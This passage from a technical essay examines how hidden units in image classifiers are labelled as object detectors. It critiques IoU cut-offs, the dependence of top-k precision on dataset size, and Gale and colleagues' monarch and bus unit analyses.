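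Even a perfectly stable ranking would only support comparisons between networks. It wouldn't establish whether a particular unit with an IoU of 0.05 should be called a tree detector. Many labels also depend on the cut-off. In the listing for the scene-trained AlexNet, 18 conv5 units have the label "tree", "grass", "road", "car" or "mountain", but only five reach an IoU of 0.10. None of the six tree units does, so with a cut-off of 0.10 the layer would have no tree detector.

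Still, some of Freiesleben's criticism goes too far. At an IoU of 0.04, anything from 4% to 100% of the mask may lie on the concept, as the table above shows, but Freiesleben treats that score as if the unit and the concept matched in 4% of cases. Freiesleben also states that only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass, but the 774 object detectors that Zhou, Bau and Torralba counted are 38% of the layer.

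An IoU of 0.30 is also better than it sounds. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) replaced the human outlines with those of a segmentation network, which is trained to outline things in pictures. That network's mean IoU was only 23.4% for objects. The mean includes many rare objects, so comparing it with the best units favors the units, but a unit that wasn't trained to outline anything is unlikely to do much better. The units' maps are also coarse. One position in a 13 by 13 map covers about 0.6% of the picture, so a unit can't trace a small object closely even if it always finds it.

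The 2020 paper gives an example of a useful unit with a low score. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a network trained on Places, has an IoU of 9.0% for airplanes. The researchers tested it on ImageNet, which has two classes of plane. With a suitable threshold on the unit's highest activation in each picture, its balanced accuracy was 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of pictures without planes that the unit correctly rejects, so this equals an informedness of .71. The unit distinguishes planes from other things quite well, although its mask fits their outlines poorly. But high balanced accuracy does not imply high precision. If the unit had the same error rate on pictures with and without planes, only about 1% of the ImageNet pictures above the threshold would show a plane, because planes are so rare in the dataset.

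Freiesleben also objects that a unit's overlap with a concept, however high, does not show that the network uses the unit for that concept. Bau and colleagues tested this in 2020 by setting units to zero. Without the four units that mattered most for "ski resort", which matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, balanced accuracy for that class fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the top 20, it fell to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Units that were important for many classes also tended to have a higher IoU, so the score is related to what the network relies on. But the team chose which units to set to zero by their effect on accuracy, not by their labels, so the experiment doesn't show that every unit with an IoU above 0.04 matters.

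### Thresholds since 2017

The 2020 paper kept the cut-off of 0.04 but doubled the share of positions above the activation threshold to 1%. A concept can now cover up to 25% of pixels and still pass, and the highest possible score for the average colour doubles to 0.11. Units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer matched eight of the eleven colours, whereas Bau and colleagues had reported one colour in AlexNet's conv5 with the old threshold. The new threshold makes it possible for more colours to pass, but it may not be the only reason for the increase, because the networks and the outlines also differ.

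*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) still applies the cut-off, using it on learned mixtures of units in a ResNet-18, and reports 407 interpretable detectors for 269 concepts, 165 of which are scenes. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) kept IoU but replaced the single threshold with five ranges of activation, and allowed labels that combine up to three concepts, such as "cat and white, or dog". For 512 units of a ResNet-18, the best combinations of human-annotated concepts had an average IoU of only 0.070 in the highest range, so scores not far above 0.04 are normal even when labels can combine concepts.

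Other recent work judges labels by whole pictures instead of outlines. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) includes Network Dissection among the methods it compares, but scores labels partly by how consistently they match a unit's activation. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) confirms a label if the unit is active for at least 80% of the pictures of the concept collected through Google Images. This cut-off tests only recall, so it can be very lenient. One confirmed unit, labelled "field", was active for 93.75% of the field pictures but also for 74.96% of the others, which gives an informedness of only .19.

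## How dataset size changes what top-k precision measures

Top-k precision uses the same number of images however large the dataset is. Sixty images are 0.03% of the 200,000 photographs that Zhou and colleagues ran through their networks, but 0.008% of the 721,536 in Gale and colleagues' dataset. A larger dataset contains more images with extreme activations, so the 60th-highest activation rises, which raises the threshold at which the unit counts as "on".

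### How much of a class fits into 60 images

If a concept appears in $C$ images and a unit's top-k precision is $p$, then $pk$ of those images are among the top $k$, and

$$\text{recall} = \frac{pk}{C}$$

Gale and colleagues' dataset has 1,241 images of monarch butterflies, so a unit's top 60 images can include at most 4.8% of them. To score above the 75% cut-off, a unit needs at least 46 monarchs in its top 60, or 3.7% of the class. Every unit that passes as a monarch detector therefore has a recall between 3.7% and 4.8% over its top 60 images, regardless of how it responds to the other monarchs.

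Two units can have the same top-k precision but rank the rest of the dataset very differently. Suppose 1,000 of a million photographs show a lamp, and units A and B have the same 60 top images, 57 of them with lamps. Both units have a precision of 95%, but the other 943 lamp photographs come next in unit A's ranking and last in unit B's.

If we lower the threshold to admit 1,003 images, unit A finds all 1,000 lamps with three false positives, while unit B still finds only 57 and has 946 false positives. Given one random photograph with a lamp and one without, unit A almost always activates more for the one with the lamp. Unit B activates more for the one without about 94% of the time, so apart from its top 60 images, it is an excellent detector of photographs without lamps.

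Unit B is contrived, and a trained network is unlikely to contain a unit like it. If a unit's activations vary smoothly, we can infer something about its weaker responses from its strongest ones. But even then, its top-k precision depends on the size of the dataset.

### One unit, six datasets

Suppose a unit's activations for photographs without lamps follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For photographs with lamps, the curve has the same shape but a mean of 3. One photograph in 1,000 shows a lamp. If $Q(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution above $t$, the threshold that admits 60 of $n$ images is the $t$ that solves

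$$0.001\,Q(t-3) + 0.999\,Q(t) = \frac{60}{n}$$

The first term is the share of all images that show a lamp and exceed the threshold. The second is the share of all images that exceed the threshold but show no lamp. Precision is the first term divided by the sum of both.

| Images in the dataset | Images with lamps | Activation threshold | Top-60 precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 2.55 | 11% | 67% |
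| 60,000 | 60 | 3.24 | 40% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 3.45 | 54% | 32% |
| 200,000 | 200 | 3.77 | 73% | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 4.58 | 96% | 6% |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 5.51 | 99.7% | 0.6% |

The unit is the same in every row. With 10,000 images, even a perfect unit couldn't score above 17%, because there are only ten lamps. With 200,000 images, the size of Zhou and colleagues' dataset, the unit scores just below the 75% cut-off, which it would pass at about 215,000. With 721,536 images, it would score 94%.

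A photograph with an activation of 3.5 counts as "on" in the dataset of 100,000 and as "off" in the dataset of a million. The next layer receives the same 3.5 in both cases, so the change doesn't reflect any difference in the network.

This unit's informedness is highest at a threshold of 1.5, halfway between the two means, where the curves cross. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. Recall there is 93% and the false-positive rate is 6.7%, so informedness is .87. In the dataset of a million, 933 lamp photographs and about 66,700 others exceed the threshold, so precision is 1.4%, compared with 96% for the same unit and images at a higher threshold.

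The top-60 score can still rank units within a single dataset. On a million images, units with a lamp mean of 1, 2 and 3 would score about 4%, 40% and 96%, which matches their order by maximum informedness (.38, .68 and .87). The score also separates weak units from strong ones at any realistic dataset size, because the weakest of the three would need more than $10^{17}$ photographs to reach 75%. It becomes misleading when researchers compare scores from datasets of different sizes, or treat 75% as the same standard on all of them.

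### The same effect in document search

People who evaluate search engines noticed this effect in the 1990s. A search engine scores every document for a query, much as a unit produces an activation for every photograph, and evaluators often report the precision of the top 10 or 20 results.

In *Scaling Up the TREC Collection*, Hawking, Thistlewaite and Harman (1999) describe a test in which seven research groups ran 50 queries on a collection of 7.5 million documents and on a 10% sample of it. Judges read the top 20 results for each query. All seven groups had higher precision on the full collection, by 28% to 61%. Precision for the group from City University in London, for example, rose from 0.320 on the sample to 0.515 on the full collection with the same search engine.

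Hawking and colleagues offered five possible explanations, which are not mutually exclusive. One is the model above, with separate normal distributions for the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents. If the distributions stay the same and the collection grows, the threshold for the top 20 rises, and relevant documents make up a larger share of those above it. Another is that the sample has fewer than 20 relevant documents for some queries, just as the smallest dataset above has only ten lamps. A third applies only to search engines, many of which score a document partly by how rare its words are in the whole collection. A trained unit's activation for a photograph doesn't depend on which other photographs are in the dataset, so in this respect the normal-distribution model suits units better than search engines.

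Cormack, Lhotak and Palmer (1999), in *Estimating Precision by Random Sampling*, worked out how to correct for the size of a collection. The top $k_1$ documents of a random sample of size $n_1$ should have about the same precision as the top $k_2$ of a sample of size $n_2$ when

$$\frac{k_1 + 1}{n_1} = \frac{k_2 + 1}{n_2}$$

One test used a collection of about 540,000 documents, with 200 random subsets of each size down to 4,200 documents. The curves of precision against $(k+1)/n$ were nearly the same for the different sizes.

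By this rule, the top 60 of 200,000 images correspond to the top 219 of 721,536, and the top 60 of 721,536 correspond to the top 16 of 200,000. The conversion is only approximate for the two studies of image units because their photographs are not random samples of the same population.

Robertson (2007), in *On Document Populations and Measures of IR Effectiveness*, asked which measures estimate a property of the population a collection comes from. Precision above a fixed score estimates one such property, the probability that a document with at least that score is relevant. Precision at a fixed rank doesn't estimate any property of the population, and under assumptions Robertson considers reasonable, it approaches 1 as the collection grows.

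In Robertson's simulation, the precision of the top ten documents fell from 0.400 in a population of 12.8 million to an average of 0.152 in samples 1/32 that size. Precision barely changed when the number of top documents shrank in proportion to the sample, from 0.150 for the top 320 in the population to 0.152 for the top ten in the samples.

### Why the tails decide

The formula for precision in the first section becomes simpler in terms of odds. With base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, it is

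$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

*On score distributions and relevance* (Robertson, 2007) uses this form for search results. The first factor stays fixed if the dataset grows by adding more of the same kind of photograph. Recall and the false-positive rate are the shares of the two distributions above the threshold, called their *tails*. A larger dataset raises the top-60 threshold, so the score depends on how the ratio of the two tails changes as the threshold rises.

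For the normal unit, the ratio is 14 at the threshold of maximum informedness, about 126 at the top-60 threshold for 10,000 images, and about 24,000 at the top-60 threshold for a million images. The ratio keeps growing as the threshold rises because, at an activation of $a$, the height of the lamp curve divided by the height of the other curve is $e^{3a-4.5}$. Each extra unit of activation multiplies the odds of a lamp by $e^3$, or about 20, so the score approaches 100%.

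But not all distributions behave this way. Suppose the share of other photographs with an activation above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, and the lamp photographs follow the same exponential distribution, shifted up by 3. Above an activation of 3, the ratio of the tails is

$$\frac{e^{-(t-3)}}{e^{-t}} = e^{3} \approx 20$$

at every threshold. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the odds are 20 to 999 and precision is about 2%. This is true for any dataset of more than about 1,200 images. The top 60 will contain one or two lamps on average, whether we collect 10,000 photographs or 10 billion.

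The exponential unit is better than the normal one by the other measures. All lamp photographs have activations above 3, compared with 5% of the others, so its informedness is .95, against .87 for the normal unit. But on a million images, top-60 precision is 96% for the normal unit and 2% for the exponential one. A worker looking at those 60 images would not call the exponential unit a lamp detector. Top-k precision can therefore underrate a unit that responds to every lamp and overrate one that responds strongly to only a few.

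*On Retrieval Properties of Samples of Large Collections* (Madigan, Vardi and Weissman, 2003) proves that the precision of a search engine's top results usually rises with the size of the collection, but approaches a constant for some distributions of scores.

Top-k precision can even fall as the dataset grows. Robertson's paper on score distributions describes the most popular model of search-engine scores, in which relevant documents have normally distributed scores and irrelevant ones have exponentially distributed scores. Far enough out, an exponential tail is always thicker than a normal one, so the very highest scores belong mostly to irrelevant documents. Robertson considers this a theoretical flaw, because a search engine with this property would improve if it shuffled its top results at random. That argument is good for search engines, which people build to rank documents by relevance,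 but weaker for hidden units, which training doesn't assign to any concept. If another pattern activates a "lamp" unit more strongly than lamps do, the unit's top-k precision will fall as a growing dataset includes more examples of that pattern.

Precision depends only on the order of the images, so stretching or compressing the scale of activations leaves it unchanged. The shape of either distribution alone therefore doesn't determine which case applies. If we replace each activation $a$ of the normal unit with $e^a$, both distributions get very long tails, but the top 60 images are the same and the score still approaches 100%. Setting negative activations to zero, as AlexNet does, doesn't change the top 60 either, as long as at least 60 images have positive activations.

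Researchers can get some idea of a unit's tails by computing its precision at several values of $k$. Under Cormack and colleagues' rule, the top 60 of 100,000 images are comparable to the top 609 of a million. Precision that falls steadily as $k$ increases suggests tails like the normal unit's, and flat precision suggests tails like the exponential unit's. This method works only within the range of the data, since 100,000 images can't show how the unit would respond to the most extreme images in a collection of a billion.

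### Adding photographs of other things

So far, the share of lamps has stayed the same as the dataset grew, but real datasets often grow by adding new classes. If we add nine million photographs without lamps to the million photographs with 1,000 lamps, the number of non-members grows tenfold. The normal unit's top-60 precision falls from 96% to 77%, because about 14 of the 60 images now lack a lamp instead of two or three. The unit still passes, with exactly the 46 hits it needs. If the added photographs had included the usual share of lamps, its precision would have risen to 99.7%.

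This may explain an old disagreement about search engines. In their textbook, Salton and McGill expected precision to fall as a collection grows. Hawking and colleagues suggest that the pair may have assumed that the share of relevant documents would fall too. Precision can rise or fall, depending on which documents are added.

The order in which researchers collect data also matters. In *Measuring the Search Effectiveness of a Breadth-First Crawl*, Fetterly, Craswell and Vinay point out that the earlier experiments assumed uniform sampling from a single population. They studied a large web crawl whose early pages differed considerably from the later ones. Their measure, which gives more weight to relevant pages near the top of the first 100 results, began to level off early in the crawl.

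Image datasets aren't uniform samples either. Lamps are probably more common in photographs of bedrooms than in photographs of goldfinches, so a lamp unit would probably have scored higher on the SUN scenes alone, even though using only those scenes would have cut Zhou and colleagues' dataset by about half.

### Three ways to set the threshold

Instead of a fixed count of images, researchers can use a fixed fraction of the dataset, or set $k$ to the number of images that show the concept. Here are all three methods for the normal unit, with the threshold of maximum informedness for comparison:

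| Threshold | Images "on" out of 100,000 | Precision | Recall | Images "on" out of 1,000,000 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 60 | 54% | 32% | 60 | 96% | 6% |
| Top 0.5% | 500 | 13% | 65% | 5,000 | 13% | 65% |
| $k$ = class size | 100 | 40% | 40% | 1,000 | 40% | 40% |
| Maximum informedness | about 6,770 | 1.4% | 93% | about 67,700 | 1.4% | 93% |

A fixed count is convenient because people can look at 60 images but not at 5,000. But the score then depends on both the unit and the size of the dataset, and a reader who sees only "96%" can't tell how much each contributed.

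With a fixed fraction, precision and recall approach stable values as the dataset grows. Network Dissection also uses a fixed fraction, but its 0.5% threshold applies to positions in activation maps instead of whole images. Oikarinen and colleagues define the highly activating images as a top fraction when they describe Zhou and colleagues' method mathematically. On a single dataset, a fixed count and the matching fraction select the same images, because the top 60 of 200,000 are also the top 0.03%. They select different numbers of images when someone repeats the test on a dataset of another size.

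Stability matters for statistical guarantees. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that the label with the highest score on a random sample of images is close to the best label for the whole population. How close depends on how quickly the score converges and on the number of candidate labels. Top-60 precision is a poor fit for such a guarantee because, for units like the normal one, it converges to 100% regardless of how well they separate lamps from other things.

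A fixed fraction can be much larger or smaller than the fraction of images that show the concept. If 0.1% of images show a lamp and 0.5% are "on", at least four fifths of the "on" images have no lamp, so a perfect lamp detector would have a precision of only 20%. The normal unit's 13% is much closer to this maximum than to 100%. If the concept appears in 5% of images, precision can reach 100% but recall can't exceed 10%. Precision at a fixed fraction also varies more between samples when they are small. In Robertson's simulation, its standard deviation was 0.016 for samples with 160 top documents and 0.092 for samples with ten.

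Setting $k$ to the class size removes both limits, since a perfect detector then has 100% precision and recall. Precision and recall are always equal at this $k$, because each is the number of hits divided by the class size. For the normal unit, both are 40%. In the dataset of 60,000 images, which has 60 lamps, this method selects the same images as the top 60.

This method requires knowing how many images in the whole dataset show the concept. That's easy for ImageNet's classes, but not for a label a worker has just made up. The threshold also changes with the label, so a unit might be "on" for 1,000 images when tested for lamps and for 20,000 when tested for furniture. And you can't tell from a score of 40% how strongly the unit responds to the other 60% of lamps. Their activations could be just below the threshold, as most of them are for the normal unit, or all zero.

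All three methods also depend on the mix of photographs. When we add the nine million photographs without lamps, the normal unit's precision falls from 13% to 1.3% with a fixed fraction, and from 40% to 22% with $k$ set to the class size. If we fix the activation threshold, at 1.5 for example, recall stays at 93% and the false-positive rate at 6.7%, as long as the new photographs activate the unit no more than the old ones did. Precision would still fall from 1.4% to about 0.14%, because there are ten times as many photographs without lamps that can activate the unit.

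## How high-scoring units respond to the rest of ImageNet

The lamp units in the previous section were invented, but Gale and colleagues recorded how real units with high scores respond to photographs outside their top 60 or 100, first in a 2019 paper and then in a longer 2020 article. Their recordings are good evidence that a high top-k score can mislead, but they don't support the broader conclusion Gale and colleagues draw, that image-classification networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

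### 5,210 units and 721,536 photographs

The team ran all 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet's 2012 collection through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, about 56%. They recorded the activations of 233 units in conv5, 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7, chosen at random because they lacked the time to record every unit. Since only correctly classified photographs were kept, if a butterfly unit has zero activation for a photograph of a butterfly, AlexNet classified that photograph correctly without the unit.

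Gale and colleagues found 14 units in fc7 (0.6% of those they tested) with a precision above 90%, far above the mean precisions reported earlier.

None of the hidden units was localist. To measure how far each one fell short, the team used *recall at perfect precision*. They ranked the photographs by activation, counted how many came before the first one from a different class, and divided that count by the size of the class. A localist unit scores 100%. The mean was below 0.25% in all three hidden layers, or fewer than two photographs for an average class of 722.

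The highest recall at perfect precision of any hidden unit was 8%, for unit 255 in fc7 (fc7.255). Its strongest images are monarch butterflies, and its top-100 precision is 97%. The dataset has 1,241 monarchs, so a score that rounds to 8% requires at least 94 of them to rank above the first photograph of something else, and a precision of 97% allows at most 97. A worker who looked at this unit's top 60 images would therefore see only monarchs. The score excludes the other 92% of monarchs because a single photograph of something else ranks above them.

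This test is harsh even for output units. In their 2019 paper, Gale and colleagues also applied it to AlexNet's fc8 units, which averaged only about 5% recall at perfect precision. The goldfinch unit, one of the best in the layer, scored 8.4%, so fc7.255 does about as well as units that training assigns to a class. The mean rises to about 80% after the final step that turns scores into probabilities. That step compares all 1,000 output units on the same photograph, so a goldfinch with a modest goldfinch score can still get a high probability if its other 999 scores are lower. Ranking photographs by one unit's activation omits this comparison. A recall of 8% at perfect precision is therefore weak evidence that a hidden unit is a poor detector.

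### Three units for one butterfly

The units with the highest top-100 precision in fc6 and fc7, and the unit with the highest maximum informedness, all respond to monarch butterflies. Monarchs are very distinctive and unusually easy for AlexNet to classify. It correctly classified 1,241 of the roughly 1,300 photographs in the class.

They describe unit 1199 in fc6 (fc6.1199) in the most detail. The last row of this table uses their count of 596,734 photographs with an activation of exactly zero:

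| Threshold | Photographs "on" | Monarchs among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 60 | 59 | 98% | 4.8% |
| Top 100 | 100 | 95 | 95% | 7.7% |
| Any activation above zero | about 125,000 | 1,169 | 0.9% | 94% |

Precision is already falling within the first hundred photographs. Only 36 of the 40 in places 61 to 100 are monarchs, or 90%.

Gale and colleagues point out that the top 60 images include only 5% of the monarchs. This isn't evidence against the unit, because even a perfect monarch detector would do no better, as the previous section showed.

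The lowest-ranked monarchs are better evidence. The activation is zero for 72 monarchs, or 5.8%. The 2019 paper shows examples with zero, average and maximal activation, and all are recognisable as monarchs. It also notes that zero is by far the most common activation for a monarch. This makes the problem look worse than it is, because AlexNet sets every negative value to zero, so many different values are recorded as the same one, while positive activations are spread over a range up to 95.

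The unit also favours monarchs well below its top 60 images. It has a positive activation for 94% of monarchs but only about 17% of other photographs, so even a threshold of zero gives an informedness of .77. The mean activation is 39.2 for monarchs and about 1.6 for everything else, the latter inferred from the unit's CCMAS, a score that compares the two means.

### Checking the 99% figure

In their 2020 article, Gale and colleagues report that at the threshold where informedness is highest, over 99% of the photographs above the threshold are false alarms for fc6.1199 and for unit 3290 in one of the fully connected layers. The lowest figure for any unit was 96%.

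As the first section explained, these must be false-discovery shares, not false-positive rates. The article's false-alarm rate for fc6.1199 confirms this. It is .02 at the top-60 threshold, where one photograph in 60 is not a monarch. One in 60 is .017, which rounds to .02, whereas the false-positive rate would be one in 720,295.

Even so, "over 99%" is slightly too high for unit 3290, as the first section showed, and the same is true of fc6.1199. If a unit's informedness is $J$ and its recall is $r$, its false-positive rate is $r - J$. With 1,241 monarchs and 720,295 other photographs,

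$$\text{false-discovery share} = \frac{720{,}295\,(r-J)}{720{,}295\,(r-J) + 1{,}241\,r}$$

This share increases with recall, so its upper limit is its value at the highest recall the unit could have. That recall is 100% for unit 3290 and 94.2% for fc6.1199, because no threshold above zero can include the 72 monarch images that have zero activation in fc6.1199.

| Unit | Maximum informedness | Highest possible recall | Highest possible false-positive rate | Highest possible false-discovery share |
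|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3290 | .91 | 100% | 9% | 98.1% |
| fc6.1199 | .82 | 94.2% | 12.2% | 98.7% |

The false-discovery share is mostly a result of how rare monarchs are, which matters much more for the argument than whether the share is 98% or 99%. If unit 3290's share is between the reported minimum of 96% and the limit of 98.1%, its recall must be between 95% and 100% and its false-positive rate between 4% and 9%. On a dataset with equal numbers of monarch and non-monarch photographs, 92% to 96% of the photographs above the same threshold would show monarchs.

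The choice of threshold also contributes. There are 580 times as many other photographs as monarchs, so lowering the threshold to include one more monarch raises informedness as long as it lets in fewer than 580 other photographs. Gale and colleagues call the threshold that maximizes informedness the unit's "ideal threshold", but someone who wanted to find mostly monarchs would set it much higher.

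Part of the criticism still holds. At its threshold of maximum informedness, unit 3290 is "on" for at least 28,000 and possibly as many as 65,000 photographs that aren't monarchs. They outnumber the monarchs by at least 24 to one. A photograph of a monarch is 11 to 24 times as likely as another photograph to exceed the threshold, so the unit carries a lot of information about monarchs. But if "monarch detector" means that an active unit indicates a monarch, unit 3290 usually gives a false alarm, except near the very top of the ranking.

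Across units, top-k precision also poorly predicts responses to the rest of the images. In the normal-distribution model of the previous section, units with higher top-k precision also had higher maximum informedness, but in AlexNet the correlation between the two was only 0.15. One reason may be that each measure uses the class that scores highest on it, so a unit's two scores can refer to different classes. Unit 0 in fc7, for example, has its highest precision for orangutans but its highest CCMAS for maypoles.

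### What volunteers saw in synthetic pictures

Gale and colleagues used *activation maximization* to make the synthetic pictures they showed to volunteers. This method adjusts the input to a picture-generating network step by step to increase a unit's activation while keeping the picture realistic. The team made 100 pictures for each of 256 conv5 units, 2,048 fc6 units and 995 output units. They asked 333 volunteers, five or six per unit, whether a unit's pictures had an object, animal or place in common.

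| Layer | Units for which at least 80% said yes | Of these, units whose label matched the class of the most activating photograph |
|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 4.3% | 34% |
| fc6 | 3.1% | 23% |
| fc8 (output) | 59.3% | 95% |

In conv5, 4.3% is only 11 units, so the 34% is very uncertain. Eleven is far fewer than the 59 object units in Zhou and colleagues' slides for an ImageNet network of the same design. The two studies used different pictures and asked different questions, but the gap suggests that a theme that is obvious in real photographs can be hard to recognise in synthetic images. A recognisable object was not a sign of high selectivity either. Most of the units with recognisable pictures had a recall at perfect precision well under 1%, according to the 2019 paper by Gale and colleagues.

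### Units labelled "bus"

To test labels from Network Dissection, Gale and colleagues looked at every unit labelled "bus" in one layer of three image classifiers: VGG-16 trained on Places (seven units), GoogLeNet trained on Places (17) and GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet (25). They chose buses because ImageNet has three bus classes. They used the first 100 photographs of each ImageNet class, so 300 of the 100,000 photographs were of buses.

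Here are five of the 49 units, including the one with the highest IoU in each network:

| Network | Unit | IoU | Top-100 precision | Buses with activation above zero | Other photographs with activation above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (Places) | 20 | .15 | .53 | 99.0% | 49.1% |
| VGG-16 (Places) | 131 | .04 | .08 | 93.7% | 22.3% |
| GoogLeNet (Places) | 824 | .17 | .27 | 100% | 91.4% |
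| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 494 | .11 | .00 | 99.0% | 82.4% |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 582 | .08 | .58 | 100% | 83.4% |

None of the 49 units comes close to the 75% cut-off, not even unit 582, which has the highest precision. Only three exceed 50%, and nine have no buses among their top 100 photographs. However, 100 photographs drawn at random would contain 0.3 buses on average, and unit 582's top 100 contain nearly 200 times as many.

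The correlation between IoU and precision depends on the network. In the ImageNet version of GoogLeNet, it is only 0.30 across the 25 units, and unit 494, which has the highest IoU, has a precision of zero. (Two of the 25 rows in the article are identical in every column, so one may be a copying error.) The correlation is 0.42 in the Places version and 0.98 in VGG-16, where precision falls almost in step with IoU, from 0.53 to 0.08. Seven units are too few to generalise from, but the data do not show that IoU is useless for identifying the units that respond most strongly to buses.

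Unit 494's scores on the two measures are also consistent. An IoU of .11 means that at least 11% of the unit's mask lay on buses in the dataset used for Network Dissection, so up to 89% could have lain on other things. ImageNet has 997 classes that are not buses, and the photographs that activate the unit most could come from any of them. Photographs of buses activate it about three times as strongly as other photographs on average (72.5 against 22.8), but not strongly enough to reach the top 100.

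Unit 131 in VGG-16 shows the opposite pattern. Its IoU of .04 is barely high enough for a label, and its precision is .08. Yet it is active for 93.7% of the buses and only 22.3% of the other photographs, so a threshold of zero already gives an informedness of .71. The airplane unit that Bau and colleagues presented in 2020 as an example of an object detector has the same informedness.

### Are class labels a fair test?

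Scores based on class names can underrate the selectivity of a unit that responds to something other than a class, like the wheel detector described earlier. In their two papers, Gale and colleagues do not test any label written by Zhou and colleagues' workers.

Gale and colleagues partly accept this, writing that fc6.1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more frequent in monarchs than in other classes. If so, many of its false positives may be correct responses to that feature, but this does not justify the monarch label. Unit 3290 has at least 28,000 false positives, enough to fill 39 average classes, so whatever activates it is far more widespread than one species of butterfly. A better label would have to describe this wider group, but the top 60 photographs are nearly all monarchs and don't show what else belongs in it.

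ImageNet's labels can also be incomplete, since a photograph labelled only "traffic light" may well contain a bus. If only 1% of the 99,700 photographs in other classes contained one, there would be 997 photographs with unlabelled buses, more than three times the number labelled as buses. Some of the 42 supposed errors in unit 582's top 100 could be among them. The precision scores of the bus units are therefore lower limits, and someone would have to look at the photographs to find out how much too low they are.

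One of the team's checks did not rely on class labels. The team looked for buses in the four example pictures that the Network Dissection website displayed for each unit. For 20 of the 49 units labelled "bus", none of the four pictures had one. All 20 had a top-100 precision of .15 or less. So for many of these units, missing class labels are unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores.

For monarchs, unlabelled examples are a much less plausible explanation, since tens of thousands of photographs of other things would have to contain a monarch. Neither problem with class labels explains the misses, because all 72 photographs with zero activation are labelled "monarch" and AlexNet classified them as monarchs.

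### The test on fully labelled scenes

Gale and colleagues describe the 2015 evidence for object detectors in terms of the top 60 images. But Zhou and colleagues also counted missed objects in the SUN test of their scene network's pool5 units. They used the 8,220 pictures in which annotators had outlined every object, so a bus in the background would have its own label.

They report *average precision*, which is the average of precision over all levels of recall. A unit that ranks a few beds first and scatters the others through the rest of the ranking gets a low score. They also report IoU, under the name Jaccard index. These are their eight illustrated examples:

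| Object | Average precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | 81.1% | 24.6% |
| Mountain | 47.6% | 11.3% |
| Building | 47.2% | 14.6% |
| Billiard table | 42.6% | 3.2% |
| Sofa | 36.2% | 10.8% |
| Washing machine | 34.4% | 3.2% |
| Fireplace | 22.9% | 5.3% |
| Wardrobe | 12.7% | 4.2% |

The team also published full precision-recall curves for beds, sofas, desk lamps, swimming pools and cars. They concluded that many units perform very well, and that this is strong evidence that the units detect the objects.

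That description fits the bed result. Precision averages 81% even with the thresholds needed to find the hardest beds included, so the bed label clearly describes much more than a few extreme images. The other seven scores are below 50%, and the wardrobe score is poor. These scores are also harder to judge without knowing how common each object is, because a random ranking has an average precision close to the base rate. Buildings are the fourth most common object in SUN, which makes their score of 47.2% less impressive. Billiard tables and washing machines are not among the 50 most common, so their scores are probably far above chance. However, their IoU would have been too low for a label under Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04.

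The SUN pictures come from the same 205 scene categories that the network had learned to classify, so we can't infer from the 81.1% how the same units would rank ImageNet photographs. Still, the test shows that the evidence for object detectors isn't limited to the top 60 images. The better units also performed well on a whole dataset, though quality varied enormously among units with object labels.

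### How good does a detector have to be?

Much of the disagreement is about the standard for calling a unit an object detector, not about the data. In 2020, Bau and colleagues used the term for a unit with an informedness of .71 for airplanes, while Gale and colleagues did not use it for units with .82 and .91 for monarchs. The teams also plotted different samples. Bau and colleagues plotted the activations for 1,000 photographs with planes and 1,000 without, whereas Gale and colleagues plotted every photograph, which included 580 others for each monarch. Swapping the plotting methods would make the monarch units look excellent and the airplane unit look bad.

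Gale and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a detector is "a terminological point". They say one could reserve the word for perfect units, but a more reasonable standard would require a threshold at which the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. They allow that someone might defend a lower standard, but think "detector" implies more than 8% recall at perfect precision.

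Their middle standard seems sensible, but it is ambiguous in the same way as the 99% figure. If "more hits than false alarms" compares rates, unit 3290 passes easily, with a recall of at least 95% and a false-positive rate of at most 9%. If it compares numbers of photographs, the unit needs both recall and precision above 50% at the same threshold, which is much harder to achieve for a class as rare as monarchs.

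Most of the bus units would probably fail the version that compares numbers. Forty-six of the 49 have precision below 50% in their top 100, so they could pass only if precision rose as the threshold fell.

The published scores don't show whether the monarch units meet Gale and colleagues' middle standard for a detector. For fc6.1199, they cover the top of the ranking, where precision is at least 95% and recall is below 8%, and very low thresholds, where recall is high and precision is about 1%. The standard applies somewhere in between. The team published the recorded activations, so anyone can check by ranking the photographs and counting how many non-monarchs come before the 621st monarch (621 is just over half of the monarchs). If there are fewer than 621, fc6.1199 meets the standard.

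## What units respond to below the threshold

Top-k precision and Network Dissection both treat every activation below the threshold as "off". For the monarch unit fc6.1199, about 125,000 photographs produce positive activations that fall below the top-60 threshold. These weaker activations might be noise, fainter responses to the same concept, or responses to something else. Researchers have tried to find out by labeling the weaker activations separately, and by removing them to see whether the network's output changes.

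### Five ranges, five labels

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas extended Network Dissection to labels that combine concepts with "and", "or" and "and not", such as "street and not building", but they still labelled only the top 0.5% of activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco applied such combined labels to all of a unit's non-zero activations.

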